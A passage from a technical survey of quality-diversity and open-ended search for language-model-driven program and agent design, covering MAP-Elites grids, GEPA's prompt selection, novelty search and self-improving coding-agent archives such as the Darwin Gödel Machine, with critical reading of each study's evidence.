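QD(A) = Σ f(A[c]), summed over the filled cells.

Here it is 0.48 + 0.66 + 0.74 + 0.71 = 2.59.

The proposer now writes an agent that makes three short calls, costs less than a cent and scores 0.62. Its cell is empty, so the search keeps it and the QD-score rises to 3.21. The next agent makes four calls, costs three cents and scores 0.70. Its cell already holds an agent that scores 0.74, so the search discards the new one, even though 0.70 is higher than three of the five scores in the grid. The QD-score therefore stays at 3.21.

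A search that kept the four highest scores would instead have kept the agents that score 0.74, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.66, and dropped the only two that cost less than a cent. Its average score would be higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.64 for the grid. But its four agents would fill only three cells of the grid, with a QD-score of 2.11.

A grid like this also shows whether extra calls improve results. In a search over agents for competition mathematics, *ShinkaEvolve* allowed up to ten calls per problem, but the best agent used seven.

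The QD-score depends on how the user draws the cells, because finer cells let more designs count. It also combines the number of filled cells with their average score, which are worth reporting separately. Ten cells at 0.3 and four cells at 0.75 both give a QD-score of 3.0. In the Core War experiment by Donaghy and Rastogi, the group of four different models filled 28% more cells than the single process, and its average score per filled cell was about 75% higher. Better scores therefore contributed more to its higher QD-score than extra cells did. This comparison is uncertain because a Core War program's score depends on its opponents, and the groups also faced champions from other processes.

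### Versions used with language models

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes a MAP-Elites-style archive as one of AlphaEvolve's core components. OpenEvolve, an open-source system that follows the same approach, combines such an archive with islands. According to *GAE* (2026), OpenEvolve keeps the best program in each cell and builds each prompt from a parent and some of the top programs. A single grid keeps only one program per cell, so adding islands lets the system keep programs that have the same descriptors but work in completely different ways.

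*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each island its own grid and its own coding agent, which works on that island for the whole search. The agent sees a list of the programs in the grid and, occasionally, some of the best programs from neighbouring islands. It decides which program to continue from, and no rule makes it choose one from a rare cell. If it always continued from the best program, the archive would stay varied, but that variety would not affect the search.

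GEPA, the prompt search by Agrawal and colleagues, needs no descriptors because each task acts like a cell. For every validation task, it finds the prompts that share the best score. It then removes dominated prompts, those for which another prompt scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It picks a parent from the rest with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt has the best score.

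Suppose there are five tasks. Prompt P solves tasks 1 to 4, prompt Q solves tasks 1 to 3, and prompt R solves only task 5. P dominates Q, so only P and R can become parents. P is among the best on four tasks and R on one, so GEPA picks P as the parent 80% of the time and R 20%. A search that kept the two prompts with the highest averages would keep P and Q and lose R, the only prompt that solves task 5. *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out that Q stays in GEPA's pool but cannot become a parent again, because P stays there too. GEPA finally returns the prompt with the highest average, so specialists such as R matter only through their descendants.

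Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and kept the rest of the search the same. The benchmarks cover answering questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), following instructions (IFBench), checking facts (HoVer) and protecting private information (PUPA).

| Which prompts can be parents | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
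|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, starting prompt | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| The one with the best average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| The four with the best averages | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Those that are best on at least one task | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

GEPA's rule scored highest on all four benchmarks. Keeping four prompts worked no better than keeping one, perhaps because the four prompts with the best averages tended to be similar. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the test used only one model and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

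The same rule works for larger designs. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) used GEPA on two coding-agent harnesses, and one of the winning versions changed both the instructions and the code that runs shell commands.

The system in *ShinkaEvolve* has no grid. Its filter for near-copies runs before any testing and covers only programs on the same island. For agents this could save a lot, because a test may require hundreds of runs while a rejected proposal costs only a few model calls. When it picks parents, the system favours programs with high scores and few offspring. Each program gets the weight

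w = σ(λ(F − m)) / (1 + N),

where F is its score, m the median score on its island and N the number of offspring it already has. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 for a program with the median score, and λ sets the selection pressure. A program far above the median that already has nine offspring gets a weight of about 0.1. A program with the median score and no offspring gets 0.5, so it is five times as likely to become a parent.

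On circle packing, this way of picking parents did better than always picking the best program, a strategy that made quick progress and then stalled. Rejecting near-copies by their embeddings also helped considerably, but having a language model check the borderline cases added little. Neither measure guarantees new ideas. On ten programming contests, where the system started from existing programs, it often stayed close to their approach.

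A language model can assign solutions to cells when a feature is easy to recognise but hard to measure, such as the strategy an agent follows. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward et al., 2026) does this in a search for mathematics problems that are useful for training a model. A language model sorts the starting problems by setting, such as professional, economic or recreational. The search then repeatedly picks a setting whose current problem scores poorly and asks a model to rewrite a higher-scoring problem to fit that setting. Standard MAP-Elites changes a parent without a target cell and then determines which cell the result belongs in.

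A language model can also propose the descriptors. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses several grids, each with its own descriptors. The search takes parents from all of them, and every new robot behaviour competes for a cell in each grid. A behaviour that loses its place in one grid can therefore survive in another.

### Tests on prompts and programs

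In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) compared MAP-Elites with random search on seven tasks and four language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They built prompts from interchangeable parts: a role for the model, a number of solved examples, and an instruction to reason in a given number of steps. MAP-Elites changed these parts over ten rounds of 50 prompts each. The comparison used a grid of 25 cells, based on the number of examples and reasoning steps. A prompt counted as good if the model using it answered more than 55% of 50 questions correctly.

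On average, MAP-Elites found good prompts for about 17 of the 25 cells in the grid, and random search for about 13. The difference was statistically significant on only two of the seven tasks. MAP-Elites covered more than 60% of the grid with good prompts in 21 of 28 runs, compared with 6 for random search, but the 60% cutoff makes the difference look larger than it was.

The threshold for a good prompt was also very low. Six of the tasks had only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would pass, by getting more than 55% of 50 questions right, about 24% of the time. On a formal logic task, between 26% and 37% of the roughly 500 prompts in each MAP-Elites run passed, so many of them may have passed by chance. Random search is also a weak baseline, since any method that builds on its better prompts might have beaten it, even without a grid.

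The grid was more useful for showing which kinds of prompts worked. On a logical deduction task with three possible answers, MAP-Elites filled between 84% and 100% of the cells, but good prompts appeared in only 20% of them, and nearly all of those prompts contained no examples. A search that returned only the best prompt wouldn't have shown that examples hurt on this task.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran a much larger controlled test of search methods, which they call harnesses. They tried 30 methods with four language models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline was a greedy search that always changes the best program so far. They then added the features of OpenEvolve step by step:

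- a larger set of top programs to choose parents from;
- an occasional parent from the whole history of the search;
- more rounds with fewer new programs in each;
- extra example programs in the prompt, MAP-Elites to keep these examples varied, and several islands.

Within each of the 12 combinations of model and problem, all methods had the same number of model outputs. Choosing from more top programs gave no significant improvement on its own. Occasionally taking a parent from the whole history helped in some combinations and hurt in others. The full versions of OpenEvolve often did worse than simpler ones, and no method was reliably best across the combinations.

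This is strong evidence against using the full OpenEvolve recipe by default. It is weaker evidence against MAP-Elites, because the grid was combined with other changes and mainly affected which examples the model saw. Each method had only five runs per combination, and the main comparison used the best of the five. All three problems have exact scores, so the results may not carry over to agents.

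Kumar and colleagues tested the grid in Core War by replacing it with a single cell, so that the search kept only the best program. The search then performed worse, especially in later rounds. Because this change removed the whole population as well as the separation into cells, the result shows that the search benefits from keeping several programs, but not that a grid is better than an ordinary population of the same size.

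### Where the method breaks

MAP-Elites protects variety only in the features the user has chosen. Offspring from one cell can replace the designs in other cells, so one idea can fill a whole grid in versions that differ in cost and number of calls. This contradicts the argument in *KernelFoundry* (2026), which uses the algorithm to speed up programs for graphics chips, that the archive cannot collapse because each cell evolves independently. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best designs in different cells are likely to share much of their make-up.

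The opposite problem occurs when very different designs have the same descriptors. An agent that takes a majority vote over five answers and an agent that writes one answer and revises it four times both make five calls. If they also cost about the same, the algorithm keeps only the better one.

The choice of descriptors can also determine whether a stepping stone survives. In the earlier example, a coding agent's score dropped when it began to write its own tests, and rose only once it also used the results. If the extra step moves the weaker version into an empty cell for agents that make more calls, the search keeps it and may later find the better one, but if it stays in its parent's cell, the search discards it. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith, 2026) lists this loss of stepping stones among the weaknesses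 of MAP-Elites.

Descriptors that a language model assigns can be just as superficial. In one example from Röpke and colleagues, a question about fog crossing a city becomes a question about fog crossing an experimental field. The new version counts as scientific instead of environmental, but the numbers and the solution are the same. Their system deliberately keeps the old solution so that the answer remains correct. In a search over agents, similar relabelling would fill cells without adding new behaviour.

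A second weakness is that the number of cells grows quickly with the number of descriptors. With ten ranges per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and three give 1,000. Vassiliades and Mouret point out that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, and agent searches can rarely run that many. Peng and colleagues use ten ranges per descriptor but test only 30 new programs per island. With two descriptors, those programs and the starting program could fill at most 31 of the 100 cells.

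In a sparse grid, the rule for keeping designs does little to select for high scores, because the first design in each cell gets a place whatever its score. Each search in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* tested 30 designs and typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so at least half of the designs typically got a place this way. The searches partly compensated by favouring high-scoring designs as parents.

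With a small budget, it makes sense to start with a few large cells. Mouret and Clune describe a version that splits large cells into smaller ones as the search goes on. Another version fixes the number of cells in advance, so adding a descriptor doesn't add cells. It spreads one point per cell over the range of possible descriptor values and assigns each design to the cell with the nearest point.

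Noisy scores cause a different problem, because a lucky design can occupy its cell for a long time. Suppose an agent that would solve 60% of all possible tasks scores 70% by luck on a sample of 50, and the search stores that score. A better agent with a true success rate of 65% then has slightly less than a one in five chance of beating that score on its own sample of 50. The grid confines each lucky agent to one cell, but the same problem can occur in every cell.

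Noise also makes the QD-score misleading. *GAE* notes that the QD-score never falls, since a new design either fills an empty cell or improves on the one already there. With noisy tests, this is true only of the recorded scores. A worse design can replace a better one by luck, so the QD-score can rise while the designs get worse. Similarly, a prompt in GEPA that solves a hard task once by chance may keep the best score on that task, and GEPA may continue to use it as a parent.

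Retesting stored designs reduces the problem but uses part of the budget. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes Extract-MAP-Elites, which regularly takes designs out of the archive and rescores them. Röpke and colleagues face a related difficulty, because errors can build up when a model rewrites the same problem many times. Their search regularly replaces a small share of the stored problems with clean ones from the starting set.

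Finally, some cells may stay empty because the proposer never writes a design that belongs there. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can be empty either because no such design exists or because the search failed to find one. In the worked example, an agent that makes seven calls for less than a cent may be impossible. Standard MAP-Elites has no specific mechanism for filling empty cells.

The way a search makes new designs can affect how many cells it fills. Hutchinson and colleagues used MAP-Elites to train a simulated two-legged robot and changed only how the search varied its controllers. Random changes to a single parent filled 66% of the cells on average over 20 runs. Methods that also used a second parent filled between 73% and 81%.

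Language models favor certain kinds of design, and Donaghy and Rastogi warn that a model's blind spots become permanent gaps in the archive. In the mutation chains without selection, the model typically produced only about ten different program skeletons in 300 steps. If each skeleton had its own cell, such a chain would fill about ten cells, however large the grid.

Röpke and colleagues name the target cell in the prompt, which may help if the model can write a design for that cell but rarely does so unprompted. If the model can't write one, another model might be able to. In Donaghy and Rastogi's system, a program from another process can fill an empty cell in the local grid but can't replace a design already there.

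## Open-ended search and archives of self-improving agents

Once a search has filled the fixed set of cells in a MAP-Elites grid, it can only improve the designs they hold. Open-ended search instead aims to keep producing new and useful designs indefinitely. It usually stores them in a growing archive, where a mediocre design can still become a parent many rounds later. Since 2025, several research groups have applied this idea to coding agents that edit their own code.

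### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took the idea to its extreme with novelty search, described in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). It ignores the goal when picking parents and favours designs that behave differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. A search that rewards progress toward a deceptive objective discards these stepping stones.

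The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance to the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μ_k, in the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ).

A design gets a low score if many others already behave like it. The archive also holds old behaviours, so a design that returns to one of them also gets a low score.

In their best-known experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends come close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it, so the obvious score, how close the robot ends up to the goal, can mislead the search. Novelty search considered only where each robot stopped and favoured those that stopped somewhere new. It solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in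 3 of 40.

Novelty search works well in a maze because the floor is small and a robot has to learn to get around walls to keep reaching new places. But a coding agent can keep failing a task in new ways without improving, so agent searches combine novelty with a performance score.

### What counts as open-ended

The usual definition of open-endedness comes from Hughes and colleagues (2024), and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites it. A system is open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of things it produces both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

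- The sequence is novel if later items eventually become harder to predict from the same history. For every T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- It is learnable if a longer history always helps, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Random strings fail the second condition, because seeing more of them doesn't help anyone predict the next one. A search that keeps rewording one idea fails the first, because its later designs are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. Whether an archive meets both conditions can also depend on the observer, so the answer might differ between a programmer and a language model.

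The agent searches below take the idea of an archive from this field but keep a fixed set of tasks. Once an agent solves nearly all of them, further search can bring little improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks together with the agents, which would bring the search closer to being fully open-ended.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Real agents can't produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead. Each of its agents proposes changes by editing a copy of its own code.

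The search begins with a single agent that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its base model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive.
2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change in a copy of its own code.
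4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.
5. Add the agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Like *ShinkaEvolve*, the search favours parents with high scores and few children, but it compares scores with a fixed midpoint of 50% instead of the median. Each agent gets the weight

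w = σ(10(α − 0.5)) / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves, n is the number of its children that can still edit code, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to become parents.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines of a file, and it tried again if its first attempt had changed no source code.

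Two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues see these dips as evidence that stepping stones are valuable. That is plausible, but a score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a small dip may be due to chance.

### What the archive contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested three reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot figures in the table come from the 50 tasks used during the search.

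| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most, leaving the Polyglot score where it started. But the version without an archive also did not select parents by score. The latest agent became the next parent however badly it performed, as long as it could still edit code. So the result mainly shows that a search needs a way to go back after a bad edit.

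The version that always edits the best agent is a better test of whether stepping stones help, because it can recover from a bad edit but never builds on a weaker agent. The full system's advantage over this version is smaller, at about ten points on SWE-bench and four tasks out of 50 on Polyglot. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a system that also always edits its best agent.

Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The smaller gaps between the full system and the reduced versions are therefore uncertain. The budgets also differed. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the version without an archive and the one in which the original agent makes every edit cost about $10,000 each.

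Scores have risen considerably since then, largely because base models have improved. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) used the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with a newer model, and their starting agent solved 52.0% before any search. Their best evolved agent solved 72.1% of those tasks and 96.7% of the full Polyglot benchmark.

### Choosing parents by their descendants or their novelty

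The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent which is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is only weakly correlated with how well its descendants do. They therefore judge an agent by its whole family. If C(a) contains agent a and all its descendants so far, the estimate of its potential is

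tests passed by C(a) / tests taken by C(a).

Suppose agent A solves 5 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 3 of 10 each, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its two children solve 6 and 7. A scores higher than B, but A's family has passed 11 of 30 tests and B's has passed 17, so the search is more likely to build on B. The search draws a random plausible value for each agent's potential and edits the agent with the highest draw, so it occasionally picks agents with few tests.

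The system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, and it tests one agent on one task at a time, so it can stop testing a new agent that keeps failing. It scored 56.7% on SWE-bench, higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine and the system that always edits its best agent, and used less computing time.

Pooling descendants' results this way may reduce diversity, though. Each success by a grandchild raises the estimates for its parent and grandparent, which makes the search more likely to add to the same family. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead lowers an individual agent's weight each time it produces a working child.

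Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, bring back a form of the novelty score. They describe each agent by which tasks it solves and calculate its average cosine distance to its four nearest neighbours. The two agents with the highest value of

success rate × √novelty

become parents. Each parent then produces one child, using the code changes, logs and test results of both. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent works only from its own history, so a useful discovery in one branch never reaches another.

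With equal numbers of evolved agents, this method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both methods switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so the new model explains part of the improvement over the starting agent, but not the difference between the methods. Weng and colleagues changed how parents were chosen and how experience was shared at the same time, so the comparison can't show whether novelty helped.

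### Letting agents edit the improvement step

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 always diagnoses failures with the same prompt, handwritten for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by putting the proposer and the task-solving code into one program that the agent can edit. The rule for choosing parents is nearly the same, but the midpoint is the average of the three best scores instead of a fixed 50%, so it rises as the agents improve.

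They tested the system on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Each version had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives median test scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
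| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Improvement step fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

These results are stronger evidence for the archive than the single runs of 2025, but removing the archive again removed selection as well as old designs, since each new agent then replaced its predecessor even if it was worse. The zeros for paper review also exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, and a search that never fixed this stayed at zero even if its base model could judge papers.

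Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the full system beats both reduced versions at p < 0.05 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They presumably used the one-sided version, because with five pairs of runs the two-sided version cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. The evidence that an archive helps is still good, but less precise than the significance level suggests.

The edited improvement steps also worked when transferred to a new task, grading mathematical proofs. They produced a gain of 0.620, while 50 rounds with the original improvement step had produced a median gain of zero. The agents had added a memory of past attempts and a record of which changes had helped, among other things. Such gains are not guaranteed, however. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a test of another system, AIDE², in which an evolved agent and a human-designed one improved the same starting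 program. The evolved agent finished at 0.780 and the human-designed one at 0.782.

### Learning from the whole population

In one run of the group-evolution method, Yan and colleagues found that the best agent solved 43 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, while all the agents in the population together solved 52. This gap suggests that the best agent lacked some useful abilities that other agents had. Their own method, Population-Centered Evolution, is meant to pass on such abilities by using every tested agent as evidence.

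Before a parent changes its code, a language model compares how all earlier agents handled one task. It reports how often each outcome occurred, suggests an explanation for the pattern, and names up to three files to inspect. On one task, 10 of 17 agents had submitted an empty answer, and giving them more retries had not reliably helped. The next agent therefore got a check that detects empty answers and tries a limited number of times to repair them.

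Yan and colleagues compared the two methods using the same models, the same starting agent and the same rule for choosing parents. Each run had ten generations of two children each. The table shows averages over two runs on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot, with 60 tasks in each case.

| Benchmark and method | Best agent | Population coverage | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, group evolution | 70.0% | 84.2% | 14.2 |
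| SWE-bench, population-centred | 75.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot, group evolution | 85.6% | 100% | 14.4 |
| Polyglot, population-centred | 99.4% | 100% | 0.6 |

The gap narrowed because the best agents improved, while coverage stayed almost the same. On tasks not used in the search, the new method led 102 to 98 out of 140 on SWE-bench and 160 to 149 out of 165 on Polyglot. The benefit therefore looks real, though small on SWE-bench.

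It is less clear that the original gap came from complementary skills. Yan and colleagues took the best group-evolution agent from one Polyglot run and ran it five more times. It averaged 92% but solved each of the 60 tasks at least once, so five runs of one design achieved the same coverage as a whole population. At least on Polyglot, much of the gap could be luck that no change of design would capture.

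Another measure gives a similar result on SWE-bench. Yan and colleagues looked at tasks that an earlier agent had solved but neither parent had. Children solved 35.6% of these with population-wide evidence and 33.1% without it, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. On Polyglot the figures were 72.9% and 44.6%, although better agents would solve more of these tasks anyway.

How the method presents the evidence seems to matter more than how much there is. In single Polyglot runs, giving the diagnosing model a separate summary of every agent gave a best score of 93.3%, while three versions that combined the evidence into outcome counts, a general observation or both reached 98.3% to 100%. This agrees with the earlier results on search histories, where showing a proposer the full history often worked no better than showing it a good selection.

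### Unlike agents or many relatives

All agents in these archives descend from one starting agent, so some similarity among them is unavoidable. Whether the search explores separate branches depends largely on how it selects parents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents does little to protect small families, because it counts an agent's children and ignores its other relatives. Suppose ten related agents each solve 50% of their tasks and have one working child, and an unrelated agent has the same score and no children. Each of the ten gets a weight of 0.25 and the unrelated agent gets 0.5, so the rule still picks one of the ten as the next parent 83% of the time.

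Yan and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agents in six Polyglot runs, three for each method. In three of the six runs, a single second-generation agent was a parent of most or all of the later children (16 of 16, 30 of 36 and 14 of 16). Since each child learns from two parents but inherits the code of only one, about half of these children were modified copies of that agent. Even so, a few early agents heavily influenced the later ones.

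The formula for combining score and novelty may have caused some of this reuse. Two agents that each solve 58 of 60 tasks must share at least 56 successes, so their cosine distance is at most 0.034. If all of such an agent's neighbours are this close, its combined score is at most 0.18. An agent that solves only 42 tasks, and whose neighbours solve all 60, has a distance of 0.16 and a combined score of 0.28. The search would pick the weaker agent as a parent because its extra failures count as novelty. In two of the three runs, the agent the search kept reusing had solved 42 or 43 tasks.

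Reusing a mediocre agent did no obvious harm. In the population-centred runs, the largest gains by a child over its parent were 17, 19 and 18 tasks, and all three parents had scored below the median. This is partly expected, since weak parents have more room for improvement, but a search that always edited its best agent would have missed these gains. Yan and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on a diverse population or on an agent with a rare skill; keeping ordinary agents available seems to have been enough.

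An archive's size is a poor measure of its variety, because many of its members may be nearly useless. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports that in coding runs of the Hyperagents system, a median of 5% of generations produced an agent that solved at least four of ten preliminary tasks. The median was 45% with a method that predicts the effect of a change before making it.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, merge separate branches to make better use of them. Their system stores both winning and losing variants, combines agents that solve different tasks, and accepts a merged agent only if it solves every task its parents solved. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the evolved harness raised the score by 7.7 points to 83.2% with the same base model. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so some of this gain may be overfitting. Merging also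 reduces diversity if the merged agent is then used as a parent for most later agents.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Counting an agent's children or comparing the tasks it solves cannot show whether a new agent contains an interesting idea. Some open-ended searches therefore ask a language model to judge how interesting the agent is, in place of a human. In Meta Agent Search, the proposer already reviews its own ideas for novelty.

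A language model used as a judge could easily narrow the search. Language models often favour the same familiar answers, and a model that rarely proposes an unusual design may also rate it too low. Using the same model as proposer and judge would make this worse, because both would have the same biases. The experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents don't test these effects. A direct test would run the same search with several judges and compare which designs each one keeps.

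The closest evidence concerns models that direct a search by diagnosing failures. Yan and colleagues took three situations from a finished run and had a model diagnose each one five times. Given only the parents' records, the model proposed changing the agent's instructions in 12 of 15 cases, its control flow in two and its tools in one. Given the population-wide evidence as well, it proposed changing the instructions in eight cases and the control flow in seven. This is a small test of one model, but it suggests that an archive can hold many possible parents while the model directing the changes keeps proposing the same kind of edit.

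## Whether more diversity gives better results

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that a search that keeps more variety often doesn't end with a better design, although most of the methods described so far are based on the assumption that it does. Many successful runs lose variety as they improve, and much of their late progress comes from adjusting an existing design.

### Searches that improve by narrowing

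*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* compares 15 language models, each used to propose new candidates in the same evolutionary search. The comparison covers eight tasks and about 72,000 candidates. There were two tasks of each of four kinds: planning a round trip (through 30 or 60 cities), writing prompts (for summarising or simplifying text), finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. All runs on a task started from the same candidates and lasted 30 generations, so they differed mainly in the model used.

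The researchers measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. Neither the average novelty of a run nor the novelty of its first generation predicted the final score. The best predictor was how often a generation produced a new best candidate. It explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the model's score on the task without search.

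This predictor is less informative than it sounds, because all runs on a task start from the same best score and the final score is that score plus the sum of the improvements. A run with more improvements will therefore tend to finish higher, whatever caused them. The finding does show that good runs mostly advanced in many small steps, while weaker ones made an occasional large jump and then stalled.

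In a second analysis, of single steps from parent to child, a larger average distance between the two went with a lower final score (standardised coefficient −0.33). The coefficient shrank to −0.02 after the researchers accounted for how often children beat their parents. Large changes therefore seem to lower the final score mainly because they are less likely to produce a child that beats its parent.

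A model's skill at making improvements was partly separate from its skill at the task. Without a search, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 53.3 out of 100, and a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored 42.8. After the search, the Mistral model led with 81.6 and GPT-4o scored 77.4.

More novelty raised the chance of a new best score when the candidates in a generation were similar to each other, but this benefit faded when they were widely scattered. For example, if a search has settled on coding agents that run tests before they submit an answer, a new way of choosing the tests would make a new best score more likely, while a jump to agents that debate each other probably would not.

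The researchers also intervened directly in the search by pairing two models that did about equally well without a search, one good at making small improvements and the other bad at it. They had the weaker improver write a growing share of each generation. On the 60-city routes and one of the bin-packing tasks, results got steadily worse as its share grew. On prompts for summarisation, the decline was smaller and less consistent.

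This is better evidence than a correlation, but replacing a model changes more than its skill at refinement, as the researchers acknowledge. It also doesn't show that mixing models is harmful in general, because the second model was chosen to be worse at refinement. In the Core War experiment, where a grid protected unusual programs, four different models filled more of the grid's cells than four copies of one model.

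The study's choice of models and its selection rule limit what it can show about diversity. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and include GPT-3.5 Turbo and several with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so today's proposers are much stronger. The selection rule was fixed and greedy, with parents drawn only from the top 20% of the pool, which meant eight candidates in most tasks and two in prompt writing. An unusual candidate with a mediocre score could never become a parent, so the study couldn't detect its value as a stepping stone to better ones. The study shows that a model which writes more novel candidates isn't a better proposer under greedy selection, but it didn't test whether the same model would do better with a rule that protects novelty.

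### Conflicting results from research agents

Two versions of one benchmark gave conflicting results on a related question, whether agents that do machine-learning research score higher when they explore more varied changes. The agents propose, code and test changes to a method. In *FML-bench* (2025), among agents using the same base model, those that explored more varied changes tended to do better. TheAIScientist and AIDE, which search broadly, tried more varied changes than Claude Code and also scored higher.

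*FML-bench* (2026) compares six agents on 18 tasks and finds no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Early progress and exploration in a consistent direction were associated with better results.

The later comparison is better for isolating the search strategy, because all six agents ran on the same infrastructure without extra parts such as their own code editors. In the earlier version, those parts could have made the broad agents better for reasons unrelated to diversity. However, removing them may have weakened some agents more than others.

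The 2026 version also offers a possible reason for the disagreement. Greedy search tended to work better on tasks where improvements were common, and broader search where they were rare. If half of all reasonable edits raise the score, a search loses little by following the first one that works, but if only one in a hundred does, it may have to try several directions before it makes any progress.

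### Tuning one program from the middle of a run

Late progress in a search may consist largely of better numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this on their recorded runs by treating each program as a structure s with a list of numeric settings θ, such as step sizes and iteration limits. They took a program from the middle of a run, kept its structure fixed and calculated the tuning gap

Δ(s) = f*_run − max over θ of f(s(θ)),

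where f*_run is the best score of the whole run. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning that one program achieves as much as all the later evolution did.

A single call to a language model chose up to eight settings and a range for each. A standard tuning program then tested 24 combinations. The first eight were random, and a statistical model of the earlier results suggested the other 16. Tuning improved 22 of 36 mid-run programs, left eight unchanged and did worse than the original settings on the other six. The tuned program matched or beat the final result of the same run in 13 of 15 comparisons. A full run typically made 134 model calls, compared with the single call used to choose the settings and ranges.

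The largest gain from tuning came on a problem about placing points so that no three form a very small triangle. The evolutionary run scored 0.521 in 100 iterations, and a program from the middle of that run scored 0.886 after tuning. The search had already found a good enough structure, so it needed tuning more than extra variety.

But this result is also a reason to protect new structures for a while. Suppose a new program scores 0.50 with its first settings and would score 0.80 with good ones, while the current leader scores 0.60 after long tuning. A search that compares raw scores will drop the better structure. Tuning each promising structure briefly before comparing them would avoid this mistake, though Pelleriti and colleagues didn't test such a search.

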